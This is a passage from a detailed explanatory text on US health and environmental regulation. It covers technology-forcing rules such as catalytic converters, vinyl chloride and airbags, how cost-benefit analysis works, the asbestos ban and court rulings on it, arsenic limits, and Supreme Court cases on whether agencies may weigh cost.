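Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require converters on every new passenger car sold there, about 10 percent of national sales. Carmakers would gain experience with mass production before they had to equip ten million cars a year. He was persuaded partly because two suppliers of converter parts also warned of production problems, even though they would lose sales from a delay. The technology was nearly ready. Six General Motors cars had now completed 50,000 miles, and three met the original standards. He estimated that emission controls would cost about $160 more on a converter-equipped 1975 car than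 on a 1973 model.

Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. Lead ruins the catalyst, so EPA also had to make sure drivers could buy unleaded gasoline.

The full standards took much longer. In June 1975, President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits through 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). His reasons were the possible health risks of converters and the benefits for fuel economy. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act delayed the hydrocarbon standard until 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard until 1981. They also loosened the final nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

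Yet by 1976 Volvo had certified a car that met even the original nitrogen oxide limit. It used a three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once. Dexter reports that early in 1975 a General Motors vice president had called this technology "a theoretical possibility". EPA later estimated that a 90 percent cut from pre-1970 levels added $746 to the cost of a car. The forecast of economic ruin was wrong, but Congress was also wrong to assume that the industry could make all the required cuts by 1976.

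### Vinyl chloride and the forecast of ruin

A workplace limit can also force companies to develop new technology, even under OSHA's feasibility mandate. Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich reported that several of its workers had died, and doctors linked the deaths to a rare liver cancer. An Italian researcher found the same cancer in rats that had breathed the gas at 250 ppm, half the level OSHA then permitted. That year OSHA cut the limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

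One opponent warned that "a valuable industry may disappear", according to the Cry Wolf Project's advocacy page *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*. Consultants for the plastics industry forecast losses of up to 2.2 million jobs and at least $65 billion in output. They were responding to OSHA's first proposal, which would have allowed no detectable exposure, and they assumed that plants would close instead of adapting.

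The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the 1 ppm limit in January 1975. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* observed that the court emphasized the danger to 6,500 workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

The industry complied and survived. Plants sealed leaks, found ways to clean reactors without sending workers inside, and stripped leftover gas from the plastic to reuse the gas. They spent roughly $250 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's own consultants had expected. As with cotton dust, the forecasters had not anticipated the cheaper methods that companies found once they had to look.

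### Airbags, and why forcing sometimes fails

In 1970, federal safety regulators required carmakers to install "passive" protection, which works without any action by the driver or passengers. The deadlines were July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for all seats. They had airbags in mind. General Motors tested airbags in 1,000 cars and then offered them as an option, but stopped after selling only about 10,000. Ford preferred a device that kept the car from starting until people buckled their seat belts, which regulators had accepted as an alternative. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American cars in 1988, and Lee and colleagues cite research that attributes this decision more to customer demand than to the rule.

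The airbag rule had a measurable target, based on injuries to a crash-test dummy at speeds up to 30 miles an hour. The rule shows that a clear target is not enough, though without one nobody could have told whether a carmaker had complied.

The penalty also has to be credible. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how regulators implement such rules strongly affects whether new technology appears. In earlier work they pointed out that the safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay. EPA could also keep uncertified cars off the market. Leventhal thought the government would never really shut the industry down, so this threat was not fully credible. But a single company that fell behind its rivals could not count on being rescued, so each had a reason to keep working.

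Lee and colleagues think this explanation pays too little attention to the technology. Chemical companies had worked on catalysts for years before the 1970 Act, and much of the remaining work was making them durable and cheap to produce. Engineers had a similar advantage with vinyl chloride, because they could improve existing equipment. Airbags worked well enough to sell in 1974, so the lack of a known research path cannot be the whole reason they failed. Few customers wanted them, and the agency let carmakers choose something else.

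An exception has to be narrow for the same reason. The Clean Air Act's suspension lasted one year and came with conditions, and Ruckelshaus used it to start production in California. The vinyl chloride rule let workers wear respirators where other controls could not yet meet the 1 ppm limit, so the limit stayed in force. By contrast, the alternative to airbags let carmakers avoid developing airbags at all.

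### Waste, lock-in and rules that work

In *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that requiring the best available technology wasted billions of dollars a year. Suppose one plant can remove a ton of pollution for $100 and another for $1,000. If each must remove 10 tons, together they spend $11,000, but the first plant could remove all 20 tons for $2,000. A uniform rule also requires the same equipment on a crowded river and on a coast where the waste does little harm.

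Ackerman and Stewart also argued that rules requiring the best available controls lock in existing technology. Companies have less reason to invent a better control if the agency may respond by requiring it. New plants usually face stricter limits than old ones, so owners have a reason to keep the old ones running. Ackerman and Stewart wanted the government to sell permits to pollute and let companies trade them, which would reward anyone who found a cheaper way to cut pollution.

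Luken and Clark, who had both worked on economic analysis at EPA, later found evidence of waste at 68 paper mills. The mills' water controls cost $96.6 million a year and produced benefits worth $36.6 million, and benefits exceeded costs at only seven mills. But they counted only the value of better recreation, such as fishing and boating, so they may have missed other benefits. Across the industry, the rules cut discharges of the main pollutants to 200,000 tons, from the 1.1 million tons that Luken and Clark expected without the rules.

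Howard Latin, another law professor, defended uniform standards in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985), published in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review*. He argued that critics compared the real defects of uniform rules with the imagined performance of tailored ones. An agency that tailors limits to each plant must know that plant's costs, the condition of the river it discharges into and the harm its waste does. It must also defend every estimate in court against a company that knows the plant better. A uniform rule needs less information, leaves less room for bargaining and is easier to enforce.

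Latin has the better argument where regulators are starting with little information, as the water program before 1972 shows. The charge of waste is stronger later, once plants have made the cheap reductions and each further ton costs more to remove. Lock-in depends heavily on how the agency words the rule. The car standards limited emissions in grams per mile without naming a device, so Honda could plan to meet them with a new engine that needed no catalyst.

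The two sides' proposals can also be combined. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that an agency can base limits on existing technology and let plants trade reductions, if it monitors emissions carefully. Trading would remove much of the waste in the two-plant example. It works less well for toxic pollutants, because people living beside one factory gain nothing from a cut at a factory in another state.

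## Weighing benefits against costs

Letting plants trade reductions lowers the cost of meeting a limit, but someone still has to decide how strict the limit should be. The term "cost-benefit" can refer to any of three tests. In the table, *B* is a rule's benefits in dollars, *C* is its cost and *k* is a number greater than 1.

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Benefits exceed costs | *B* is greater than *C* |
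| Largest net benefit | *B* − *C* is higher than for any alternative |
| No gross disproportion | *C* is no more than *k* × *B* |

In the vapor example, levels 1 and 2 both have benefits greater than their costs, but level 1 has the largest net benefit. British law applies the gross disproportion test to employers. Congress has rarely specified which test it wants, and "unreasonable risk" could mean any of them.

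Executive orders since the Reagan administration have also required agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of significant rules, according to Shapiro and Schroeder's *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008). EPA therefore analyzes the cost of its air quality standards, but it may not use the results to set them, because an executive order cannot override a statute. In such cases the analysis mainly helps the agency justify its decision to the public.

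### Steps in the analysis

The agency first describes the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. If mills are about to replace their old machines anyway, the agency should not count the cleaner air as a benefit of the rule or the expense as a cost.

Next, the agency estimates how much the rule would reduce risk. If a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 200,000 for each of 2 million people, it prevents an average of 10 deaths a year.

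The agency then multiplies those deaths by the value of a statistical life. EPA's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars before any adjustment for higher incomes. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, which would make the 10 deaths worth $137 million. These figures come from a large body of willingness-to-pay studies. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, cites a recent review of 277 such studies covering 49 countries.

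Costs and benefits often arrive in different years, so the agency discounts later ones. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years counts as *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the discount rate. White House guidance from 2003 recommends rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced them with 2 percent in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. The rate matters most for diseases that develop slowly. At 3 percent, preventing a death 30 years from now counts 41 percent as much as preventing one today, but at 7 percent it counts only 13 percent as much.

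Some effects cannot be measured or priced. The agency can describe them in words, or it can do a break-even analysis, which calculates how large they would have to be for benefits to equal costs. If the rule in the example costs $150 million a year, its measured benefits fall $13 million short. Officials would then ask whether the unmeasured benefits are worth at least as much as preventing one more death a year. The same method can calculate how likely an event would have to be for the rule to break even, which makes it useful for rare disasters.

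### The asbestos ban

Asbestos, a mineral fiber, causes lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). When EPA proposed a ban in 1986, scientists estimated that asbestos caused between 3,300 and 12,000 cancers a year, nearly all of them fatal. EPA had chosen asbestos as a test case for section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which then required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy.

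EPA had started work in 1979, and much of the delay came from an argument with the White House budget office. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023), a history that draws on internal EPA records, describes three disputes over method. The budget office wanted EPA to discount future cancers at 10 percent a year, so that a death in 30 years would count for about 6 percent of a death today. It wanted a separate analysis for each of about 30 uses of asbestos. It also wanted EPA to put a dollar value on the lives saved, which many EPA officials opposed on principle. They would count only items that already had a price, such as hospital bills and lost wages.

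The budget office concluded from EPA's early figures that the ban would leave the country $2.3 billion worse off. Yet EPA had also calculated in 1984 that a ban would cost $0.83 million for each cancer it prevented. At a value of even $1 million per case, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

Congress had not clearly asked for such a calculation. The House committee wrote in its report on the 1976 Act that weighing risks against costs did not require "a formal benefit-cost analysis", because analysts often cannot put a dollar value on the effects. After House investigators accused the budget office of obstructing the rule, the office let EPA go ahead.

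The final rule of July 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is between $2 million and $5 million per life for the rule as a whole.

### Why the court struck the ban down

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule, leaving only the bans on new uses and on products that companies had already stopped making. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for the court, looked at the products one by one and found costs per life saved far above the average.

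| Product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263M | $6–8M |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5M | $7–8M |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181M | $14–54M |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227M | $43–76M |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34M | $72–106M |

Vehicle brakes and similar products accounted for most of the remaining lives saved, more than 102, at a comparatively low cost per life. Smith noted in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years. That was more than twice the number of lives EPA expected to save by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings, at a cost of about $250 million.

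Smith's main objection was that EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing more under the Act. The five options it analyzed were all bans with different dates, although the Act also listed milder measures such as warning labels and limits on particular uses. Smith wanted EPA to start with the least burdensome measure, estimate its costs and benefits, and move to the next only if it left too much risk. EPA had considered this pointless because it had found no safe level of exposure. Smith answered that Congress had not asked EPA to reduce the risk to zero.

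The baseline had a similar defect, because EPA refused to compare the ban with workplaces that used the best controls already available. The companies claimed that stricter controls could cut exposure from brakes by up to 90 percent. If they were right, those controls could have achieved most of the benefit that EPA credited to the ban.

Smith also criticized how EPA handled time. The agency had discounted benefits from the date a worker breathed the fibers rather than the date the worker fell ill. For a cancer that appears 30 years after exposure, correcting this at EPA's 3 percent rate cuts the benefit by more than half. But EPA also did not count lives saved after 2000, which made the benefits look too small, since a 20-year-old starting work in 1991 would remain at risk for decades after the cutoff. EPA treated these later lives as "unquantified benefits" and argued that they justified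 the high cost of some of the bans.

Smith accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but he would not let EPA use them as a "trump card". If a statistical life was worth $5 million in the dollars of the time, the gasket ban would have needed to save 41 to 53 lives to break even, so saving another 9 to 21 lives after 2000 would have been enough. The pipe ban would have needed to save 26 to 45 lives, about 9 to 15 times as many as EPA had counted. Only the gasket ban was a close case, although almost 80 percent of its benefits depended on exposure estimates that EPA had adopted after its hearings, when nobody could challenge them.

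EPA's treatment of substitutes was its most serious mistake. Builders would replace asbestos pipe mainly with PVC or iron pipe, and EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. An engineering study commissioned by EPA left open whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on older cars. One of its authors predicted that extra road deaths would outweigh the health benefits, but EPA declined to estimate these deaths. Smith wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. He thought a ban on asbestos brakes for new cars looked reasonable, since most manufacturers had already switched, but he struck it down too because EPA had not ruled out milder measures.

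The criticisms of the pipe ban and the missing analysis of substitutes are convincing. The demand that EPA consider every milder measure in turn before a ban is harder to defend. The Act listed seven kinds of requirement, so applying each to about 30 uses could have meant some 200 comparisons, many of them for measures that no one seriously thought would work. The demand also put the burden of uncertainty on EPA, since a milder measure that nobody had studied was enough to block a ban.

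EPA never reissued the rule, and it did not try to ban another existing chemical under section 6 before Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. Many people concluded that cost-benefit analysis had made the statute unworkable, but Rothschild argues that the benefits would have exceeded the costs if EPA had fully counted the benefits with methods available at the time. EPA left out the risk to the general public and some known illnesses, and it assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure, against the advice of many of its own experts. Rothschild says EPA could have corrected the analysis after the ruling but chose not to, largely for political reasons.

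### Taking cost out of the risk finding

The 2016 amendments let EPA consider cost only when choosing a remedy, and the remedy must remove any unreasonable risk EPA has found. Congress also deleted the words "least burdensome" and dropped the trial-like hearings that had slowed the asbestos rule.

In the vapor example, suppose EPA finds that leaving more than 5 deaths a year presents an unreasonable risk. Under the amended Act, it can no longer choose level 1, which leaves 8 deaths, even though level 1 has the largest net benefit. It can still choose level 2 over level 3 on cost, because both remove the unreasonable risk. The amended Act is closer to a health-based mandate that lets EPA choose the cheapest adequate remedy.

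EPA used the new process for asbestos in March 2024, when it banned chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported. Eight American plants used it in equipment that makes chlorine and caustic soda. EPA immediately banned further imports for this purpose but gave the plants five to 12 years to convert, partly because water utilities need chlorine to disinfect drinking water. It gave sellers of asbestos brake parts about six months. The cost and difficulty of replacing asbestos affected the deadlines but did not stop EPA from banning it.

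Companies challenged the new ban in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025, the Trump administration's EPA told the court it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan the next month. In September 2025, however, it proposed changing how it evaluates chemicals in general, by making a separate risk finding for each use of a chemical and taking account of workers' protective equipment.

That proposal supports part of Rothschild's criticism of the 2016 deal. She argues that removing cost from the risk finding left EPA with most of the choices that had weakened its asbestos analysis, such as which people and exposures to include and whether to assume that workers wear respirators. An agency that wants to regulate less can use those choices to find no unreasonable risk, without mentioning cost. In exchange for removing cost, Democrats had also accepted limits on state chemical laws. If EPA finds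 that a chemical's risk is reasonable, states may lose the power to restrict it.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA normally sets its enforceable limit as close to the health goal as is feasible. Since 1996, it has also had to determine whether the benefits of that level justify its costs. If they don't, EPA may choose a looser limit that gives the most health protection at a cost the benefits justify.

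EPA used this power in January 2001 for arsenic, which causes cancer of the bladder, lungs and skin. The old limit was 50 parts per billion (ppb). EPA set the health goal at zero and judged that large water systems could feasibly reach 3 ppb, but it adopted a limit of 10 ppb. Its estimates are in 1999 dollars. The benefits count only bladder and lung cancer, and the costs below use a 3 percent discount rate.

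| Limit (ppb) | Cancers avoided a year | Cost a year | Benefits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19–20 | $67M | $66–75M |
| 10 | 37–56 | $180M | $140–198M |
| 5 | 51–100 | $415M | $191–356M |
| 3 | 57–138 | $698M | $214–491M |

The three tests lead to different limits. With the high benefit estimates, limits of 20 and 10 have benefits greater than their costs, and 10 has the largest net benefit, at $17 million. With the low estimates, no limit in the table passes either test, although 20 falls short by less than $1 million. Tightening the limit from 10 to 5 would cost about $235 million more and add between $51 million and $158 million in benefits, so the extra cost is between 1.5 and 4.6 times the extra benefit. A gross disproportion test with *k* at 3, applied to each step in turn, leads to a limit of 10 with the low estimates and 3 with the high ones.

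EPA chose 10 partly because it expected benefits it could not quantify, including fewer cases of skin cancer and heart disease. The new Bush administration delayed the rule in March 2001 for another review. A National Academy of Sciences panel then concluded that the cancer risk was higher than EPA had estimated, and in October the administration kept the limit at 10. As in the gasket case, the measured benefits were close enough to the costs for the unmeasured benefits to matter.

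### The case for and against balancing

Supporters of balancing want agencies to treat similar risks alike. The asbestos rule would have cost about $6 million per life saved for some gaskets and up to $106 million for shingles, and EPA had not explained why it would require so much more spending per life for shingles. EPA could not have redirected the shingle makers' money to a better use, but it can reassign its own staff. Nakayama (1992) defended the asbestos ruling as a check on wasteful regulation and cited an earlier complaint by Judge Wilkey, the dissenter in *Ethyl*, about using $7.6 million and 150 staff years of work to prevent one cancer death every 13 years.

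Supporters also think balancing exposes trade-offs that an agency would otherwise make without disclosing them. EPA made such a trade-off in the lead standard when it attributed 12 micrograms to sources other than air. A full cost-benefit analysis at least lets critics find the disputed number and change it. The asbestos case supports this argument, since the demand for a full comparison revealed that EPA had ignored deaths from PVC and bad brakes.

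Opponents answer that the benefits are much harder to count than the costs. When EPA analyzed a further cut in leaded gasoline in the 1980s, it found $34.7 billion in net benefits, and the budget office held up this result as a model for the asbestos rule. But according to Rothschild, the lead rule passed the cost-benefit test only because unleaded fuel saves drivers money on car maintenance. EPA could put a price on only some of lead's effects on children. The benefit of preventing those effects would not have covered the rule's cost, so a rule against a pollutant that poisoned as many children but did not damage engines would have failed the test.

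A cost-benefit total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Driesen objects on this basis that small costs to many customers can outweigh one person's life.

Shapiro and Schroeder, both law professors, would use cost-benefit analysis only where a statute requires it. They point out that Congress rejected it as the way to set protection levels in almost all environmental, health and safety statutes, and they consider it too inaccurate and too technical for the officials and citizens it is supposed to inform. The objection about accuracy is strong, but it applies to the other mandates too, because, as Rothschild notes, other ways of deciding when to regulate need much of the same information and many of the same value judgments. A health-based standard for asbestos, for example, would still depend on whether EPA counted the general public.

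The asbestos case supports the objection that weighing costs and benefits causes delay less clearly than people often assume. The rule took ten years, but Rothschild attributes most of that to White House interference and cumbersome hearings, and little to the analysis. Still, the requirement to balance costs and benefits gave the budget office something to argue about for as long as it wanted to hold up the rule.

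### EPA stops pricing some benefits

On January 12, 2026, EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in the economic analysis for a rule on gas-burning turbines at power plants, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the change would apply to all proposals from EPA's air office. Reducing fine particles has produced most of the monetized benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades.

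EPA argued that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner. It will still estimate changes in emissions. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that declining to price health effects does not mean ignoring them. EPA said it would resume pricing them once its models were good enough.

Uncertainty is a problem, but Resources for the Future replies that EPA had reported ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, with outside scientists supervising. EPA also questioned whether cutting pollution below the national standards has any benefit, although fine particles have no known safe level.

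EPA did not apply the same caution to costs. Health Policy Watch reported that the turbine rule would cost industry about $22.6 million a year, with no dollar figure given for health. EPA discussed uncertainty about costs in six lines of its analysis and concluded that its estimates might be too high. If uncertainty disqualifies benefit estimates, it should also disqualify cost estimates, particularly since OSHA's cost forecast for cotton dust was more than three times the actual cost.

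The 2024 soot standard shows how much the omission can change a result. EPA predicted up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032 and as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent, which implies a cost of about $600 million. Without a dollar value for the health benefits, the same rule would appear to have a net cost of about $600 million. EPA could not legally use either figure to set that standard, but it can weigh costs in writing many other air rules. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* quotes Joe Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, as saying that the agency had used these estimates to help the public understand the value of its actions.

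In 2026, leaving benefits out makes it easier to defend a weak rule. The Fifth Circuit objected to a similar omission in 1991, when EPA left out benefits it could have counted and then relied on them to defend a strict ban.

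## What courts do when the statute does not mention cost

Many safety statutes neither require an agency to consider cost nor forbid it. A judge can read that silence as forbidding, permitting or requiring the agency to consider cost. The Supreme Court adopted each reading at least once in four cases about EPA between 2001 and 2015. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote three of the four opinions.

### Two starting points

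In the cotton dust case of 1981, Justice Brennan wrote that when Congress has wanted an agency to do cost-benefit analysis, it has "clearly indicated such intent on the face of the statute". *A "Cost-Benefit State"?* (Sinden 2016) reports that the Court had said much the same in 1976 about cost and feasibility under the Clean Air Act. On this view, an agency whose statute does not mention cost has no duty to weigh costs against benefits, and perhaps no power to do so.

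In *Cost-Benefit Default Principles* (2001), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that lower federal courts, by contrast, had begun to read unclear statutes as letting agencies ignore trivial risks, consider new risks that a rule would create, and weigh costs against benefits. Congress could forbid any of this, but only by doing so clearly.

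Under Brennan's default, supporters of balancing must persuade Congress to put language about cost in the statute, while under Sunstein's, opponents must persuade Congress to exclude cost explicitly.

### Air quality standards: cost barred

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered EPA's 1997 limits on ozone and fine particles. The Clean Air Act calls for standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA had ignored cost when setting the limits, as the D.C. Circuit had required since a 1980 case about lead. All nine justices agreed that EPA had to ignore cost, and seven joined the part of Scalia's opinion that explained why.

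The trucking companies and states that sued made a good argument that cost affects health. A very strict limit could close whole industries and impoverish workers and customers, which might harm their health more than the cleaner air helped it. Scalia conceded that this was "unquestionably true", but he thought Congress had known it and had dealt with it elsewhere. The 1970 Act let EPA waive a plant's deadline if controls were unavailable and the plant was essential to public health or welfare. Like Judge Wright in the lead case, Scalia pointed to other sections where Congress had explicitly told EPA to consider cost, and he refused to read the same permission into a section that did not mention it.

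He also considered the section's importance. Most of the rest of the Act's first title depends on the air quality standards, so anyone who claimed that EPA could weaken them because of cost had to point to a clear "textual commitment". Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", he wrote, so the modest words "adequate" and "requisite" were not enough.

The companies pointed out that the Act requires EPA to collect data on the cost of controls. Scalia answered that the data are for the states, which decide which sources must cut their emissions and by how much.

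Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He would normally read a statute's silence on cost as letting an agency consider all of a rule's drawbacks. He made an exception here because the history of the 1970 Act showed that Congress wanted to force industry to develop new technology.

### Cooling water: cost permitted

Power plants draw cooling water from rivers and lakes, and the flow crushes fish against the intake screens or sucks smaller organisms into the machinery. The Clean Water Act requires intakes to "reflect the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". In *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed EPA's rule for more than 500 large existing plants, whose intakes trapped or sucked in over 3.4 billion organisms a year.

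Closed-cycle cooling, which reuses the same water, could have cut these deaths by up to 98 percent, but EPA declined to require it. EPA's rule instead required cuts of 80 to 95 percent in deaths on the screens and, at some plants, cuts of 60 to 90 percent in the number of organisms sucked in. Closed-cycle cooling would have cost $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the rule. EPA also let operators request looser limits for plants whose costs would be "significantly greater than the benefits".

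The Second Circuit held that EPA could consider whether the industry could afford a cost, and could look for the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, but could not compare costs with benefits. The Supreme Court reversed. Scalia wrote for a majority of five, and Breyer agreed that the statute allowed some comparison.

Scalia reasoned that the "best" technology can be the one that does the most good or the one that does good most efficiently, and that "minimizing" allows for degrees. Congress had used stronger words, such as "elimination" of discharges, where it wanted the greatest feasible cut in water pollution. The environmental groups had conceded that EPA need not make industry spend billions to save one more fish, and he thought this amounted to accepting that the agency could, at least sometimes, weigh costs against benefits.

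The dissenters, led by Justice Stevens, relied on the reasoning of *Whitman*. They argued that because Congress had told EPA to use cost-benefit analysis in some parts of the Clean Water Act and not in others, it meant "to control, not delegate" the choice (quoted in Gibson Dunn 2009). Scalia replied that the section on intakes lists no factors at all, so if silence barred cost-benefit analysis, it would bar every other factor too, and EPA could consider nothing. He concluded that the silence conveyed only "a refusal to tie the agency's hands" (quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Reading the meaning of silence*).

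Scalia's reply shows that a statute's silence about cost does not always forbid agencies from considering it. It explains less well why silence had forbidden this in 2001, when he drew the same inference that Stevens wanted to draw in 2009. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009), notes that the Court did not reject its earlier holding. After 2009, then, silence could either forbid agencies from considering cost or allow them to, depending on the rest of the statute.

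### Drifting pollution: cost as a way to divide the work

Pollution from one state often stops another from meeting the national air standards. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prohibit emissions in amounts that "contribute significantly" to the problem. In 2011 EPA wrote a rule for 27 upwind states. The rule covered a state only if it contributed pollution equal to at least 1 percent of a national standard in some downwind state. Covered states had to make only the cuts that EPA judged cost-effective, using the same cost thresholds for every state.

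The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because it thought each state should cut pollution in proportion to the amount it sent. Suppose states A and B each send 100 tons to a neighbor that needs the total reduced by 60 tons. Removing a ton costs $3,000 in A, which already has good controls, and $500 in B, which does not. Proportional cuts of 30 tons each would cost $105,000 in total. If B removed all 60 tons, the neighbor would get the same reduction for $30,000.

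In *Environmental Protection Agency v. EME Homer City Generation, L. P.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld EPA's approach by six votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the statute does not say how to divide responsibility among several polluters, so EPA could choose any reasonable method. She found that considering cost was efficient, and that it was fair because it placed stricter requirements on states that had done less in the past.

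In his dissent, Scalia (2014), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought EPA had rewritten the statute. He quoted the government's claim that EPA may measure a state's "significant" contribution by how much pollution "highly cost-effective controls" could remove. He objected that the cost of removing pollution has nothing to do with how much of it a state contributes.

The dissent's reading is more natural as ordinary English, but strict proportions are hard to apply when each upwind state affects several neighbors that need different cuts. Farber, in *Unpacking EME Homer*, thinks neither side fully grasped how the division would work, even in the justices' own simplified examples. The case is also weak evidence about balancing in general, because EPA used cost to choose who would clean the air, not how clean it should be. Sinden points out that the case did not involve cost-benefit analysis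 at all.

### Mercury: cost required

When Congress rewrote the law on hazardous air pollutants in 1990, it treated power plants separately because it expected other programs, such as the one on acid rain, to clean them up as a side effect. EPA was to study the remaining danger and regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding in 2000 and reaffirmed it in 2012, when it also set limits on mercury and other toxic emissions. It interpreted the phrase as barring any consideration of cost when deciding whether to regulate.

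EPA had nevertheless estimated the costs and benefits. The figures below come from the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Michigan v. EPA*.

| Effect of the mercury rule | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Cost to power plants | $9.6 billion |
| Benefits from less mercury and other listed pollutants | $4–6 million |
| All benefits EPA could price | $37–90 billion |

The cost was at least 1,600 times the direct benefits, but the total benefits were about four to nine times the cost. Almost all of the difference came from reducing fine particles and sulfur dioxide, which the same equipment removes. The direct figure was also very incomplete, because the only effect of mercury that EPA could put a price on was the IQ that children lose when their mothers eat freshwater fish caught for recreation.

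In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against EPA. Scalia wrote that "appropriate" is a broad term that naturally includes all relevant factors, and that cost is nearly always one of them. He thought it would not be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefits. Legal Planet's *Mercury Rising* (2015) quotes the opinion's qualification that the same phrase would not include cost in some settings. The Court also declined to require a formal cost-benefit analysis and did not decide whether EPA could count the benefits from other pollutants.

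Justice Elena Kagan agreed in dissent that cost is almost always relevant. But she saw no need for EPA to consider it at the start, because EPA would do so later, when it sorted the plants into groups and set their limits. At the start, EPA does not yet know what the limits will be, so it can't estimate their cost well. EPA made its finding in 2000, more than a decade before it set the final limits. Scalia's answer was partly procedural. EPA had not given the later review of cost as a reason when it made its finding, and a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave.

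Kagan had the better argument about how a sensible agency works, but the majority's reading of "appropriate" is easier to defend. The ruling had little practical effect. It left the limits in place while EPA reconsidered. In 2016, EPA compared the cost with the power industry's revenue, among other things, and found regulation still appropriate. In 2020, under a new administration, it compared the cost mainly with the $4 million to $6 million in direct benefits and withdrew the finding. It restored the finding in 2023. The duty to consider cost therefore did little to settle the outcome, which depended on the benefits EPA chose to count.

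### Does one rule fit the rulings?

| Case | Key words | What the agency was deciding | Did it weigh cost against benefits? | Did it win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust (1981) | "to the extent feasible" | How strict to be | No | Yes |
| *Whitman* (2001) | "requisite to protect the public health" | How strict to be | No | Yes |
| *Entergy* (2009) | "best technology available" | How strict to be | Yes | Yes |
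| *EME Homer* (2014) | "contribute significantly" | Who must cut, and by how much | No, but it compared the cost of cuts | Yes |
| *Michigan* (2015) | "appropriate and necessary" | Whether to regulate | No | No |

Deference to the agency explains the first four results but not the last. The Court decided the 2009, 2014 and 2015 cases under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. According to Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015), the majority assumed without discussion that "appropriate and necessary" was unclear, yet EPA still lost. *Whitman* does not really fit this explanation either. EPA won, but the Court thought the text left the agency no choice, so a later EPA could not have decided to count costs.

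The stage of the decision is a more promising explanation, but it doesn't fit every case. Congress may want agencies to ignore cost when they choose a goal and consider it when they choose the means. That fits the air quality standards and the division of emission cuts among states. But in *Entergy* EPA used cost to decide how strict to be, and in *Michigan* it had to consider cost in a finding that came before any choice of means.

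The statute's wording best explains whether courts let an agency consider cost. "Requisite to protect the public health" sets one goal for EPA to meet. "Best" and "significantly" require a comparison but don't specify the scale. "Appropriate" calls for an overall judgment. But a single word is not decisive. Section 109 also tells EPA to revise its air standards "as may be appropriate", and this did not allow EPA to consider cost, because the same section fixes what the standards must achieve.

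Sinden describes a range of analyses, from the list of pros and cons that Benjamin Franklin used for big decisions to a full economic analysis that prices every effect at every level of strictness and picks the level with the largest net benefit. She argues that the Court has grown comfortable with rough comparisons but remains skeptical of full economic analysis. Sunstein had called *Michigan* a "rifle shot" announcing the arrival of a "cost-benefit state". Sinden's reading is closer to what the justices decided, since both opinions in the case disclaimed any need to price every effect.

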